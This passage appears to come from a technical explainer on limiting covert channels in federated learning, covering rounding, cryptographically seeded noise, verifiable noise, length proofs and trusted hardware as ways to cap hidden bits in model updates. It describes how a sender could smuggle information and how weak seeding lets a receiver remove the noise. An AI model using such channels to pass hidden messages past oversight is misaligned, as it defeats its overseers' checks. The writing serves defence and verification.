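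The usual fix is to do the whole calculation in integers. The aggregator rounds every update to a fixed grid and adds noise from a discrete distribution on the same grid, which has a separate proof. It should check each update's length again after rounding, because rounding a million coordinates to multiples of $2^{-16}$ can lengthen a vector by up to 0.0076.

A receiver who works out the random number generator's seed can also subtract the noise. A 32-bit seed allows only about 4.3 billion possible noise vectors, so however large the noise looks, it can reduce the information in an update by at most 32 bits, out of roughly 8 million for the clipped and rounded update. The decoders described above would not detect this weakness because they do not search for the seed.

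The repair is to generate the noise with a cryptographic random number generator, using a fresh seed of, say, 256 bits from a physical source. The aggregator must never store or log the seed. The bound then holds only against receivers who cannot break the generator, since one with unlimited computing power could in principle try all $2^{256}$ seeds. Truly random noise would not have this limitation.

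### Convincing an outsider

A regulator or partner who does not want to take the operator's word would need evidence that every update in the sum was within the length limit, that someone other than the sender drew the noise after the updates were fixed, and that the published result is exactly the sum of those updates and that noise.

A cap on hidden bits needs both a length proof and verifiable noise. Cryptography can provide each separately, with length proofs such as RoFL's and the verifiable noise of Biswas and Cormode or of Sun and He.

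Trusted hardware is the main alternative. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that runs a program in isolation and signs a statement identifying it, which an outsider can compare with the published code. Andrew and colleagues describe how a client could use one to prove to the server that it is training as intended, without being able to read the model's parameters. For a covert channel, running the aggregator this way is more important, because the approved training program on the client may itself be the sender, and a signature would confirm only that this program ran.

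Trusted hardware avoids the heavy computation of zero-knowledge proofs but requires trust in the chip's manufacturer and in its isolation, which timing or memory access may undermine. It also identifies the program without showing that the program is correct. An aggregator that divides before it clips would produce a valid signature in every round, and exposing the error would still require test clients that send overlong updates.
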